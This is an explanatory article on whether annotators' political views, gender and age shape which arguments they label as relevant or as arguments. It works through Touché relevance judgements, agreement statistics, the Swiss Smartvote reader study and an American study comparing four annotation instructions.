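# Whether annotators' politics and social background change which arguments they count as relevant

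## What a relevance label is and why annotators may disagree about it

Argument retrieval is the task of finding passages that argue for one side or the other of a question such as "Should the death penalty be abolished?" To build and test a search engine for this task, researchers need people to read arguments and judge which of them bear on the question. Each judgement is a relevance label, and the person who makes it is an annotator (in tests of search systems, usually an assessor). Developers mostly treat the labels as facts about the arguments, but if annotators' politics, age or religion affect what they count as relevant, the labels partly reflect the annotators as well. An engine trained on those labels will then reproduce the annotators' outlook.

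The death penalty shows how this could happen. *“PageRank” for Argument Relevance* (Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour, 2017) discusses three arguments against it. The first is that courts make mistakes, so the state will eventually execute an innocent person and cannot undo the error. The second is that executions create an unacceptable link between the law and violence. The third is that the death penalty does not deter serious crime, because the likelihood of being caught and punished is what deters people. Wachsmuth and his co-authors find the argument from mistaken convictions clearer and more concrete than the one about law and violence. They think it is a matter of personal judgement whether the deterrence argument is more relevant than either.

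A reader who believes that the state punishes in order to prevent crime will see the deterrence argument as central to the death penalty debate. Another, who believes that murderers deserve to die whatever happens to the crime rate, can accept the whole argument and still consider it irrelevant, so the two can disagree about its relevance without either having misread it.

### From verdicts to a gold label

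Touché, a series of public competitions in argument retrieval, turns such verdicts into test data. *Overview of Touché 2020* (Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues, 2020) describes the first round. The organisers wrote 50 topics on controversial issues, each with a title (the question), a description of the person searching, and a "narrative" defining what assessors should count as relevant. Teams ran their systems over about 400,000 arguments from four online debate portals and submitted ranked lists. The organisers pooled the top five results of each list, which left 5,291 texts to judge. Five crowd workers rated each text from 1 (low relevance) to 5 (high relevance) or marked it as not an argument, and a majority vote decided the label.

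That final label is the gold label, which everyone afterwards treats as correct. It need not come from a vote. *Overview of Touché 2021* (Bondarenko, Gienapp and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the next round, eight student volunteers with a background in computer science first judged the same 15 arguments as a trial. They then divided the topics among themselves, so one student alone decided which arguments were relevant to each question. The organisers kept this arrangement in 2023 because the workload was high, according to *Overview of Touché 2023* (Bondarenko, Fröbe and colleagues, 2023).

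Researchers use gold labels to train systems and to score them. Many teams in 2021 tuned their rankers on the 2020 labels. Touché scores systems with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). In its simplest form, this measure divides each result's grade by log₂(position + 1), adds up the quotients, and divides the sum by the highest total that any ordering of the same results could reach, so a perfect list scores 1. Suppose a system ranks the deterrence argument first, mistaken convictions second, and law and violence third. If the assessor grades them 2, 1 and 0, the list scores 1.00. If the assessor grades them 0, 2 and 1, the same list scores 0.67.

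Projects keep only one label per item largely out of habit. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, a study of how Americans rate political images, traces majority voting to annotation platforms built around a single output, a convention that most later projects inherited. Training a model on the full spread of votes takes a one-line change to the code. A single "gold" label can hide a lot of disagreement among the people who produced it. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite a crowdsourced study of emotion recognition in which raters agreed with the majority less than half the time on average. Even among 13 experts diagnosing 427 radiological images, nobody agreed with the majority in more than 89% of cases.

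### Four senses of "relevant"

Annotators asked to pick out relevant arguments have to decide what "relevant" means. On the loosest reading, an argument is relevant if it is on topic. By that definition, a passage on the history of the guillotine counts as relevant to the death penalty question, even though it supports neither side.

Argumentation theory defines relevance more strictly. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, combined the main theories into a taxonomy of 15 qualities, two of which concern relevance. A premise is locally relevant if it contributes to accepting or rejecting the conclusion of its own argument. Argumentation within a debate is globally relevant if it helps people reach a final conclusion on the issue. A premise can be locally relevant without helping to settle the debate. For example, the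 cost of lengthy appeals counts in favour of abolishing the death penalty, so it is locally relevant, but it may not help two people settle the issue if they disagree about whether any murderer deserves to die.

Relevance can also depend on the reader. In web search, a page is relevant if it has the information the searcher wanted. A sample topic on the task page for Touché's *Argument Retrieval for Controversial Questions 2020* (2020) applies this definition to arguments. The imagined searcher has read an opinion piece calling climate change a hoax, disagrees with it, and wants arguments that climate change is real. Only arguments that support that view or oppose the hoax claim count as relevant. If the searcher held the opposite opinion, the same arguments would get the opposite labels.

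Another topic from that year is whether human activity is primarily responsible for global climate change. Under its narrative, arguments on either side are highly relevant, but arguments denying climate change are irrelevant. This rule is defensible because the question presupposes that the climate is changing. An assessor who rejects that presupposition might object that a denial bears on the question more directly than any other argument, since humans can't cause a change that isn't happening, but the person who wrote the guideline had settled this dispute before annotation began.

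Researchers also mix these senses. Wachsmuth, Stein and Ajjour wanted to study global relevance, but they asked their experts to rank arguments by how much each contributed to the acceptance or rejection of the conclusion, which is nearly word for word the definition of local relevance. Their larger aim was to assess relevance without human judgments. They proposed scoring an argument as relevant when many other arguments use its conclusion as a premise, and as more relevant when those arguments are themselves relevant, much as Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages by the links that point to them. They still had to validate these scores by comparing them with rankings made by people.

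Judging an argument relevant is different from agreeing with it. A reader can reject the claim that executions fail to deter crime and still see that, if true, it would count against the death penalty. Wachsmuth and colleagues accordingly treat relevance and acceptability as independent dimensions in the PageRank study. Relevance also differs from persuasiveness. In the taxonomy, persuasion falls under effectiveness, which means success in persuading the audience of the author's stance or confirming their existing agreement with it. A relevant argument may do neither because it is clumsy or because the audience has heard it before.

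Annotators do not separate relevance from effectiveness as clearly as the definitions do. For the taxonomy, three annotators scored 304 argumentative texts from debate portals on every quality, from 1 to 3. On average, an annotator's effectiveness scores correlated at 0.56 with their scores for local relevance and at 0.66 with those for global relevance. The correlation between the two kinds of relevance was barely higher, at 0.68. These correlations could arise because strong arguments may be strong in several respects, and because an annotator scoring 15 qualities of the same text may let a good general impression raise every score. Still, a relevance label probably partly reflects whether the argument persuaded the annotator, and political attitude seems most likely to matter there.

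### Measuring agreement

The plain percentage of matching labels overstates how far annotators agree, because two people ticking boxes at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed share of items on which the two annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept their own proportion of "yes" and "no" answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance.

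Suppose annotators A and B label 100 arguments as follows.

| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| A: not relevant | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 70 of the 100 arguments, so p₀ is 0.70. Each labels 55 arguments "relevant", so by chance both would choose "relevant" in 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025 of cases and "not relevant" in 0.45 × 0.45 = 0.2025, which sum to pₑ = 0.505. Kappa is then 0.195 / 0.495, or about 0.39, which means that their 70 per cent agreement is only about two fifths of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement.

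The size of the correction for chance agreement depends on the task, because people agree by chance less often when they have more classes to choose from. Two experts preparing the PageRank study's data agreed on 90.6% of cases when they sorted conclusions into usable claims and the rest, with a kappa of 0.69. When they sorted arguments into three classes, agreement was just 76.1%, but kappa fell only to 0.63.

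For larger groups, researchers use related measures such as Fleiss' kappa. In the Touché trials, Fleiss' kappa for relevance was 0.50 among the eight assessors in 2021 and 0.39 among the four in 2023, who judged 20 documents. These samples are small, and in both years the assessors then discussed their differences, which may have narrowed them. Each assessor went on to judge separate topics, so nobody can calculate agreement on the labels that decided the competition.

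Ranking arguments against one another seems no easier. In the PageRank study, seven experts in computational linguistics and information retrieval ranked 110 arguments under 32 conclusions. Wachsmuth and his co-authors compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Tau averaged 0.36 across all pairs of experts, and the best-matched pair reached 0.59. They had expected people to perceive relevance subjectively and took the result as support. However, subjective disagreement need not be political, and at least one of the conclusions, that strawberries are the best choice for breakfast, was not about politics.

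Kappa reflects the number of disagreements but not their pattern, which matters a good deal for political questions. In the table above, A alone accepted 15 arguments and B alone accepted another 15. Kappa is 0.39 whether these disagreements are random, because both annotators were tired, or A's 15 all favour abolishing the death penalty and B's 15 all favour keeping it.

### Where disagreement comes from

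Sirotkina sorts the commonly cited causes of annotator disagreement into five groups. Better design can reduce four of them: overlapping categories, poor material, badly designed instructions or answer formats, and differences in competence on tasks with a checkable answer. The fifth is systematic difference by partisanship, race, gender and similar characteristics, which Sirotkina regards as irreducible because it reflects how people really evaluate things. Carelessness belongs with the reducible causes. In *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024) class both inattention and poor task design as noise and distinguish them from valid disagreement.

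Unclear instructions, difficult texts and careless annotators can all affect a relevance label. If the instructions leave "relevant" undefined, one annotator may mark whatever is on the topic while another marks only what would help settle the issue. Some texts are hard to judge under any instructions. The two experts in the PageRank study disagreed about whether "I agree... the thrill is gone" was an argument for the conclusion that a tweet is fundamentally valueless. The 2020 Touché organisers guarded against carelessness by hiring only crowd workers with an approval rate of at least 95% and checking for systematic spam. These precautions would not reconcile the two readers of the deterrence argument, because they differ over what punishment is for.

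The taxonomy project gives a rough indication of how much better instructions can improve agreement. Seven of its authors first scored 20 comments using simple guidelines. Their agreement was at most 0.22 on every quality by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that suits small samples and ordered scales. After discussing the results, they refined the guidelines considerably, and three annotators then scored the main collection. Alpha was 0.47 for local relevance and 0.42 for global relevance. The new guidelines probably helped, but the comparison overstates their effect, because the later figures come from different texts and from only the two annotators who agreed most. Even in the trial, the three authors who agreed most on each quality had reached values between 0.23 and 0.60.

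The causes of disagreement can also overlap, and Sirotkina describes the border between reducible and irreducible disagreement as a continuum. For instance, if a question is vaguely worded, annotators may choose the sense of "relevant" that suits their side. Rewriting the question might then reduce disagreement along party lines. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, a review of 103 datasets, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) also caution that subjectivity does not account for all disagreement.

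If left-wing and right-wing annotators labelled relevance differently, that would not by itself show that either group had made a mistake. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (Van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025), which reports an experiment on judgements of political stance, classifies outcomes by whether annotators agree and whether the item has a correct answer. It treats disagreement along ideological lines as bias when there is a correct answer, but as valid when the text allows several reasonable readings. To apply this distinction to relevance labels, one would first have to say which sense of relevance was meant and whether that sense has a right answer.

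The same scheme gives some reason to doubt agreement between annotators. Annotators who share a background may agree because they share its assumptions, which van der Velden and colleagues call annotator sample bias. A kappa from a trial with eight volunteers with computer science backgrounds cannot rule this out.

### Weak and strong perspectivism

Perspectivism is the view that annotators' disagreement on subjective questions can be information worth keeping. Its supporters and critics argue mainly over whether the gains justify the cost and the risk of preserving noise. Researchers distinguish a weak version from a strong one, but they define the two differently.

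Frenda and colleagues call an approach weakly perspectivist if it only collects and analyses annotators' separate labels, and strongly perspectivist if it also uses them to train or test models. Sirotkina instead distinguishes the two by whether the labels are aggregated. Weak perspectivism may give some annotators more weight than others but still produces one label per item, whereas strong perspectivism keeps the whole distribution.

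Cabitza and colleagues' original wording supports two readings of weak perspectivism. They first describe it as refusing to settle for a single label per object and gathering as many raters and annotations as possible. They later add that a weak approach would then combine these labels into one, usually by some kind of majority vote. They would even count a meeting where experts discuss their views and agree on a verdict as weak perspectivism. Strong perspectivism means collecting several labels and keeping them all through training or benchmarking. The simplest way is to repeat each item in the training data in proportion to its votes. If six out of ten annotators call the deterrence argument relevant, the training data includes it six times with that label and four times with the other.

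Sirotkina also attaches a theory of truth to each version, saying that the weak one assumes a correct answer exists and the strong one assumes several valid answers coexist. This goes beyond the 2023 paper, where one reason for taking a weak approach is that raters may differ without being wrong.

The choice of definition changes how one classifies real datasets. Touché's first round, with five workers per text and a majority vote, fits the weak version given by Sirotkina and the fuller original description. By the survey's definition, it qualifies only if someone keeps the five separate verdicts and analyses them. This matters because once a project discards the individual verdicts, nobody can check whether they varied with the annotators' politics.

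## The Swiss reader study: 22 people choose relevant arguments on 27 political questions

In *Overview of PerpectiveArg2024*, Falk, Waldis and Gurevych (2024) asked 22 people to pick out the relevant arguments on 27 Swiss political questions. They also recorded each reader's political views and compared them with those of the politicians who had written the chosen arguments. Readers favoured arguments by politicians who shared their political attitude. Of the available studies, this one bears most directly on whether politics affects relevance labels, but it is small, and the readers may simply have chosen the arguments they agreed with.

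### What the readers did

The arguments came from Smartvote, a Swiss website where candidates and voters fill in the same questionnaire before an election. The site then ranks the candidates by how closely their answers match the voter's. Politools, a non-profit association in Bern, runs the site, which dates from 2003 according to Smartvote's teachers' guide, *Einführung für Lehrpersonen* (2025). In the national elections of 2019 and 2023, about 85% of candidates completed the questionnaire and about 20% of eligible voters used the site's recommendations, according to *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025).

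Candidates can also explain their answers. When asked whether they favour a tax on foods containing sugar, for example, one politician might write that manufacturers should put less sugar in food, and another that people should decide for themselves what to eat. Falk and colleagues gathered about 41,000 of these arguments, written by 3,800 politicians, for a competition between search systems. In most of the competition, an argument counted as relevant to a question if its author had written it in reply to that question, and nobody judged its relevance. The reader study added a set of test data in which readers decided what was relevant.

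Falk and colleagues recruited the readers through Prolific, a site for research participants, and paid them 25 Swiss francs an hour. The readers first gave their gender, age, civil status and religious denomination, and filled in the Smartvote questionnaire. The researchers left place of residence out of the profiles because most readers did not want to disclose it. Each reader then saw one political question at a time, with 20 arguments that politicians had written about it for the 2023 election, and selected the relevant ones. The 27 questions had 540 arguments in total. If every reader worked through every question, the study produced 594 sets of selections and 11,880 judgments on individual arguments.

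The instruction to readers matters a good deal, and Falk and colleagues describe it in three ways. In the main text, readers select arguments that they "intuitively perceive as relevant for answering the presented issue". In the appendix, they choose arguments that "intuitively address the given question from their perspective", or that are intuitively relevant "to them". Under the main text's wording, a reader could try to judge what would help anybody answer the question. Both appendix wordings make the judgment personal, so a reader who picked only arguments that suited their own views would have followed the instruction correctly. None of the three wordings defines relevance, whereas Touché's narratives did.

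### How closely readers matched authors

For each trait, Falk and colleagues compared the arguments a reader selected with a random sample of the available arguments. Suppose a reader sees 20 arguments, five of them by politicians who share the reader's political attitude. Random choices would match the reader's attitude 25% of the time on average. If four of the reader's eight choices come from like-minded politicians, the match rate is 50%, or 25 percentage points above chance.

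A single result like this could easily be luck. The probability that eight random picks include at least four of the five matching arguments is

[C(5,4) × C(15,4) + C(5,5) × C(15,3)] / C(20,8) = 7,280 / 125,970 ≈ 0.058

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Roughly one random selection in 17 would therefore look at least this partisan. If the same reader did as well on most of the 27 questions, luck would no longer be a plausible explanation.

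Falk and colleagues found that readers "highly" matched the authors they chose on political attitude and important issues, and "moderately" on age and gender. The paper's text gives no percentages, confidence intervals or significance tests for these matches, and the percentages appear only in a chart with no accompanying table. The data could supply the missing numbers, but Falk and colleagues release the data only on request, according to the dataset's catalogue record, *Perspective Argument Retrieval* (Falk, Waldis and Gurevych, 2024). The text therefore supports a claim about the direction of the effect but not about its size.

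The paper is also inconsistent about demographic traits. In the introduction, Falk and colleagues write that readers selected arguments according to their political standing but not demographic traits "like age or denomination". In the appendix, they report the moderate match on age and gender. Perhaps they considered a moderate match too weak to mention, but in the introduction they deny an effect of age outright. They report no match on denomination in the appendix, which is consistent with the introduction.

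Even a real match on gender or age could be a by-product of politics. Suppose ten of the 20 arguments were written by left-wing politicians, six of them women, and the other ten by right-wing politicians, two of them women. A left-wing woman who picks at random among the left-wing arguments will choose female authors 60% of the time, compared with 40% if she picked among all 20. Her choices would match on gender even though she ignored it. Falk and colleagues don't report a comparison of male and female authors with the same politics, which they would need to rule this out.

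The measure also makes it hard to compare one trait with another. If men wrote 16 of the 20 arguments, random picks would match a male reader's gender 80% of the time, so a male reader who chooses only men is 20 points above chance. A reader who shares a political attitude with five of the authors, and picks all five among eight choices, is 37.5 points above chance. Most of the politicians in the data were men, so an equally strong preference for similar authors can look weaker for gender than for politics.

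### How far 22 readers can take the argument

Falk and colleagues sorted people into nine political categories, such as "left and conservative", but the 22 readers fell into only four of them. If they were evenly spread, each of the four had five or six readers, but some may have had only one or two. The study has no evidence on the other five categories. It therefore cannot establish that people across the political spectrum favour their own side, let alone that they do so equally.

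The large number of verdicts does not make up for the small number of readers, because one person's choices on all 27 questions reflect the same habits. A few strong partisans could produce the whole result. If six readers matched their own side 50 percentage points more often than chance and the other 16 showed no preference, the average would still be almost 14 points above chance. Falk and colleagues call the results first insights and ask for more extensive studies.

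Every argument shown was already on topic, which limits how far the result applies to search engines. A reader who counted any on-topic argument as relevant would have selected all 20 and matched like-minded authors exactly as often as chance predicts. The study could therefore detect political differences only in how people choose among on-topic arguments. Touché's assessors also had to judge off-topic texts that search systems had retrieved by mistake. A socialist and a conservative can easily agree that such texts are irrelevant, so politics probably explains a smaller share of the variation in the Touché labels.

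The study's format may also have encouraged partisanship. Someone who selects from a list of 20 arguments is likely to compare them and pick favourites. Touché's crowd workers graded every text, so they could mark an opposing argument as highly relevant without leaving out one they preferred.

### What Smartvote's scores measure

Smartvote calculates both "political attitude" and "important issues" from the same policy questionnaire, so if readers matched authors on both, those would not be two independent findings. According to *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, the questionnaire had 75 questions in 2019 and 2023: 60 about policies, seven about values and eight about public spending.

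Political attitude comes from the site's "smartmap", a chart with a left-right axis and a liberal-conservative axis. According to Smartvote's *Federal elections 2023* (2023), that year's map uses correspondence analysis, a statistical technique that places people with similar answers close together. Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) explains that the calculation starts from the average profile of answers, measures how far apart the individual profiles are, and then reduces these distances to the two dimensions that capture most of the variation.

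Smartvote doesn't assign questions to the axes in advance. It names the axes afterwards and acknowledges that the names are subjective. The left-right axis mostly reflects questions about taxes, property and the welfare state. The liberal-conservative axis captures much less of the variation and mixes more subjects, so "liberal" and "conservative" are less precise descriptions than "left" and "right". Positions are also relative to the other candidates, so the middle of the map may not be the political centre. Falk and colleagues then divided the map into nine categories, so two people with nearly identical answers can fall into different categories if a boundary runs between them.

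Important issues come from a second chart, the "smartspider", which scores a person from 0 to 100 on eight goals:

- an open foreign policy
- a liberal economic policy
- a restrictive financial policy
- law and order
- a restrictive immigration policy
- expanded environmental protection
- an expanded welfare state
- a liberal society

In Smartvote's *Methodenbeschreibung* (2026) for this chart, answering "yes" to a standard question earns 100 points, "rather yes" 75, "rather no" 25 and "no" 0. If a "no" supports the goal, Smartvote reverses the points. It then adds up the points and divides the sum by the highest possible total. Suppose six questions concern environmental protection, and "yes" favours it each time. A person who answers "yes" to two, "rather yes" to three and "rather no" to one earns 200 + 225 + 25 = 450 points out of 600, a score of 75.

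Smartvote defines this score as agreement with a goal, from 0 (none) to 100 (strong), so it does not measure how much a person cares about the issue. A campaigner for open borders may score 0 on "restrictive immigration policy", and Falk and colleagues would then not count immigration among the campaigner's important issues. Someone who approves of every environmental measure but never thinks about the environment would score 100. Falk and colleagues also do not state how high a score has to be before they count the goal as important.

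Smartvote lets voters give extra weight to questions they consider important, but according to its *Frequently asked questions*, the weights change only the voting recommendation, not the two charts. SwissCommunity's article *Online guidance for voters ahead of the federal elections* also misreads the scores as measures of importance. It concludes from a sample candidate's chart that environmental issues play "a somewhat less important role in his thinking", but the chart can show only that he agrees less with expanding environmental protection.

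The match on important issues therefore adds little to the match on political attitude, since both mean that readers chose arguments by politicians who had answered policy questions much as they had. The 27 questions came from the same election as the arguments, and readers filled in the same questionnaire as the politicians, so a reader and an author who share an attitude have probably often given the same answer to the question the argument is about. If so, readers' preference for authors who share their attitude may be little more than a preference for arguments they already agree with, as when supporters of a sugar tax pick arguments for it.

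### Three explanations for the match

Falk and colleagues describe a screen that showed the question, the 20 arguments and a list of those already selected. They don't mention it showing the writers' names or parties. If readers did not know who had written an argument, they must have responded to its text, where the most obvious political cue is which side it takes.

The simplest explanation is that readers picked the arguments they agreed with. A supporter of the sugar tax, asked which arguments are intuitively relevant, may just tick the ones in favour of it. Falk and colleagues do not separate agreement from relevance. They write that users "tend to prefer arguments that align with their political attitudes" and then describe such arguments as ones the user finds "convincing or relevant". If this explanation is correct, the labels reflect the readers' opinions and are little help in understanding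 how politics affects judgements of relevance.

Alternatively, readers may have tried to judge relevance fairly, but their attitudes made arguments they agreed with look better. Psychologists have found this effect in judgements of evidence. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave two invented studies to 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. One study reported that executions deter murder and the other that they don't. The experimenters varied which research method went with which result, so that neither side's study was better overall. Students on each side still rated the study that supported their view as more convincing and better conducted.

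Charles Taber and Milton Lodge found a similar pattern for arguments about gun control and affirmative action in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs* (2006). Participants rated arguments for their own side as stronger, even though the experimenters asked them to set their feelings aside. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, largely to rebut them.

Both experiments concern the strength of evidence and arguments, so they do not establish that attitudes distort judgements of relevance. But annotators' scores for effectiveness and relevance tend to rise together, as in the taxonomy study. A bias in judging strength could therefore easily carry over into relevance labels, particularly when nobody has defined relevance.

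A third possibility is that readers understood "relevant" differently. This would add noise, but it would not by itself make them favour their own side. Readers who select every argument on the topic lower the match with their own side to chance. Readers who select only arguments that would settle the question raise it only if they also find their own side's arguments more decisive.

Readers may also have disagreed about what matters most in a political question. If one person sees the sugar tax as a matter of public health and another as a matter of personal freedom, they will find different arguments relevant, as with deterrence in the death penalty debate. Since such values tend to go with political attitudes, readers would choose arguments by like-minded authors without being biased or misreading anything. Under van der Velden and colleagues' distinction, this would be valid disagreement.

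Agreement seems the most likely main cause, because the instruction was personal and didn't define relevance, and readers chose from a list that contained arguments from both sides. But all three causes could have operated at once, and the match rate would look the same whichever was responsible.

Falk and colleagues' data could narrow the possibilities somewhat, because each argument's stance on its question is recorded. Researchers could look only at arguments on the same side and check whether readers still prefer those by like-minded authors. For instance, some left-wing politicians might oppose a sugar tax because poorer households spend more of their income on food. If left-wing opponents of the tax prefer this argument to one about the nanny state, they are responding to more than its stance. If this preference disappears among arguments on the same side, stance explains it, but readers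 could have favoured their own side either by reporting agreement or by evaluating the arguments with bias.

### A design that would separate them

A better study would ask about agreement and relevance separately. Romberg and colleagues found that several datasets on argument quality already record annotators' stances on the topic or their personality traits. They also describe one in which a representative sample of German internet users rated how strong they found arguments from a political opinion platform. Recording stances is therefore practical, but researchers would also need to vary the questions and the arguments to tell the explanations apart.

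Researchers could first recruit a few dozen readers from each political category and ask for their position on every question. Each reader would then judge arguments one at a time, including some that are plainly off topic. Half the readers would judge only relevance. The other half would first say whether they agreed with the argument, so that they could express their opinion before judging its relevance. Within each half, some readers would be told that an argument is relevant if its claims, supposing they are true, should affect the answer in either direction. The political gap is the difference between how often readers call arguments for their own side relevant and how often they call arguments for the other side relevant. Comparing the four groups would show how much of this gap depends on the lack of an agreement question and how much on the lack of a definition.

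The arguments should include pairs that differ only in their result, as in the death penalty experiment. One version might report that sugar consumption fell after another country introduced a tax, and the other that it did not. If the finding matters when it favours the tax, it matters when it counts against the tax. A reader who calls only the congenial version relevant is therefore applying a double standard, whatever that reader thinks the question turns on. The explanations predict different results:

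| Main cause of the match | Does a separate agreement question shrink the gap? | Once readers have stated their agreement, do they still rate a congenial result as more relevant than its reverse? |
|---|---|---|
| Readers reported what they agreed with | Yes, considerably | No |
| Attitudes made congenial arguments look better | Only a little | Yes |
| Readers disagreed about what the question turns on | Only a little | No |

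Differences in values should also produce a distinct pattern. A reader who cares mainly about freedom should find arguments about freedom relevant on both sides, including the argument that a tax leaves people free to buy what they like. Researchers could test this by writing arguments about health and arguments about freedom for each side of the tax question.

The author's politics and the argument's position should also vary independently, so that some left-wing authors argue for typically right-wing positions and vice versa. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. In debates reconstructed from the website Debate.org, left-wing users had a conversion rate about 4.8 percentage points higher than right-wing users. Since left-wing users usually defend left-wing positions, this difference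 could be due to the person, the position or both. The researchers therefore also tracked progressive and conservative positions separately in conversations where they controlled the argument.

To analyse the reader study, researchers could model each verdict as

log-odds(reader i calls argument j relevant) = aᵢ + bⱼ + β × agreementᵢⱼ + γ × same attitudeᵢⱼ

The term aᵢ allows for readers who call nearly everything relevant, and bⱼ for arguments that nearly everyone accepts. The coefficient β measures the effect of agreeing with the argument, and γ measures any remaining preference for authors who share the reader's political attitude. If γ were large without agreement in the model but about zero with it, shared attitude would have mattered only because like-minded people agree. The study also needs the separate groups and the reversed results, because the model could not distinguish readers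 who judged agreement instead of relevance from readers whose agreement distorted their judgement of relevance.

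## Four definitions of an argument, applied by liberal and conservative women and men

Falk and colleagues never told their Swiss readers what "relevant" meant, so their study cannot show how far a political gap depends on the instructions. Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining* by giving each annotator one of four sets of instructions. They had 1,013 Americans, balanced as evenly as possible among liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men, label 600 sentences about cloning and the minimum wage. Under three sets of instructions, liberals and conservatives labelled the sentences differently, and conservative men accepted the most sentences as arguments. Under the fourth, they found no significant difference.

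These annotators judged whether a sentence was a claim or an argument on the topic, which is close to relevance but not the same. A sentence that argues against the minimum wage is normally relevant to whether to raise it, but so is a sentence that only reports how many workers earn the minimum, and that argues for neither side. One of the four instructions comes especially close to relevance. It derives from *Towards an argumentative content search engine using weak supervision* (Levy, Bogin and colleagues, 2018), which calls any claim that supports or contests the topic a "relevant claim".

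### The four instructions

All four instructions come from earlier projects in argument mining, the automatic detection of arguments in text. Annotators could apply them to a sentence such as "Small shops cannot afford a $15 minimum wage" (an invented example).

| Instruction | What a sentence needs | Verdict on the invented sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Any claim | An opinionated statement, whichever side it helps | Claim |
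| Stance | A statement that clearly supports or contests the topic | Accept, as a point against |
| Reasons | Evidence or reasoning that someone could use for or against the topic | Doubtful |
| Evidence | A clear position on the topic, a meaning that stands on its own, and convincing support | Reject |

The any-claim instruction comes from *Annotating Perspectives on Vaccination* (Morante, van Son and colleagues, 2020), a study of online debates about vaccines. Annotators saw the topic but did not have to consider it. "Shop owners always exaggerate" would therefore also count as an argument, although it is not about the minimum wage.

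The other three instructions tie the judgement to the topic. For the stance instruction, Levy and colleagues give the rule of thumb that annotators should accept a statement if it sounds natural after "I think [topic], because" or "I don't think [topic], because". "I don't think we should have a $15 minimum wage, because small shops cannot afford it" sounds natural, so "small shops cannot afford it" passes.

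The reasons instruction and the 600 sentences both come from a 2018 collection of web sentences by Christian Stab and co-authors. Under this instruction, one careful annotator might accept the invented sentence because it names a harmful consequence, while another might reject it as a bare assertion.

The evidence instruction is the strictest. *Will it Blend?* (Shnarch, Alzate and colleagues, 2018) required a sentence that could sway someone's opinion and backed up its claim. The invented sentence would probably have to cite a survey of shop owners to qualify. However, politics could affect what annotators find "convincing", since a reader who already believes that high minimum wages close shops may find the sentence convincing as it stands.

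Annotators did not always follow the strict rules. One sentence says that a higher wage makes young and low-skill workers more expensive to hire, and all 16 people who saw it accepted it. It cites no evidence, so those given the evidence instruction should arguably have rejected it.

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues also had to adapt the instructions. The stance and evidence projects had used proposals as topics, such as banning the sale of violent video games to minors. The 600 sentences had only "cloning" or "minimum wage" as a topic. This makes "supports the topic" ambiguous, because a person can favour having a minimum wage and oppose raising it.

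### Who accepted more sentences

The annotators came from Prolific. Each received one instruction and about ten sentences, all chosen at random. Every sentence received 16 labels from different people, one for each combination of instruction and group. Each combination had between 61 and 66 annotators.

For each instruction, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of the labels differed by politics, gender and age:

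| Instruction | Politics | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim | not significant | not significant | not significant |
| Stance | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 | not significant |
| Reasons | p ≤ 0.0001 | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.01 |
| Evidence | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.001 | p ≤ 0.0001 |

Under the three topic-dependent instructions, conservatives accepted more sentences than liberals, and men accepted more than women. The paper shows these gaps only in a chart, where none is much above 15 percentage points.

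The tests for the stance and reasons instructions compared all three labels that annotators could choose (for, against, and no argument). A low p-value could therefore mean that liberals and conservatives differed over which side a sentence supported, even if they accepted the same number of sentences. Some of the published stance labels also look reversed. For example, the paper lists the sentence about more expensive low-skill workers as favouring the minimum wage. The evidence instruction offered only "accept" and "reject", so its result is the clearest sign that conservatives accepted more sentences.

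The tests also treat all labels as independent, although each person gave nine or ten. Suppose two labels by the same person correlate at 0.1 because some people say yes more readily than others. The data then carry as much information as a sample smaller by a factor of

1 + (9.5 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.85

With three labels and two groups, p equals e^(−χ²/2), where χ² is the test statistic. A p of 0.01 corresponds to a χ² of 9.2, and dividing that by 1.85 raises p to 0.08. The same division raises a p of 0.0001 only to 0.007. Both groups labelled the same sentences, which makes the test somewhat too cautious and offsets part of the increase in p. The political difference under the reasons instruction is therefore fairly secure, but the one under the stance instruction could be chance.

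The table also does not establish that the instructions differ, because a significant gap under one instruction and a non-significant gap under another may be nearly the same size. Testing for a difference would require comparing the gaps themselves, and the paper reports no such test for label frequencies.

Even if the gaps differ, the reason is unclear. The any-claim instruction is the only one that leaves out the topic, but it is also the least demanding. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that task complexity does not explain the group differences. But they concede that it might explain the differences in how many sentences people accept, and the p-values for politics are lowest under the two most demanding instructions. An instruction that left out the topic but required evidence would help to separate the effect of topic from that of task complexity.

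### Gender and politics together

Conservative women labelled more like liberal men than like conservative men. Conservative men's labels differed from those of every other group, and most from those of liberal women. A study that recorded only politics would have combined conservative women and men and missed much of this variation. Conservative men were older on average, but a further analysis found no sign that age explained their higher acceptance rate.

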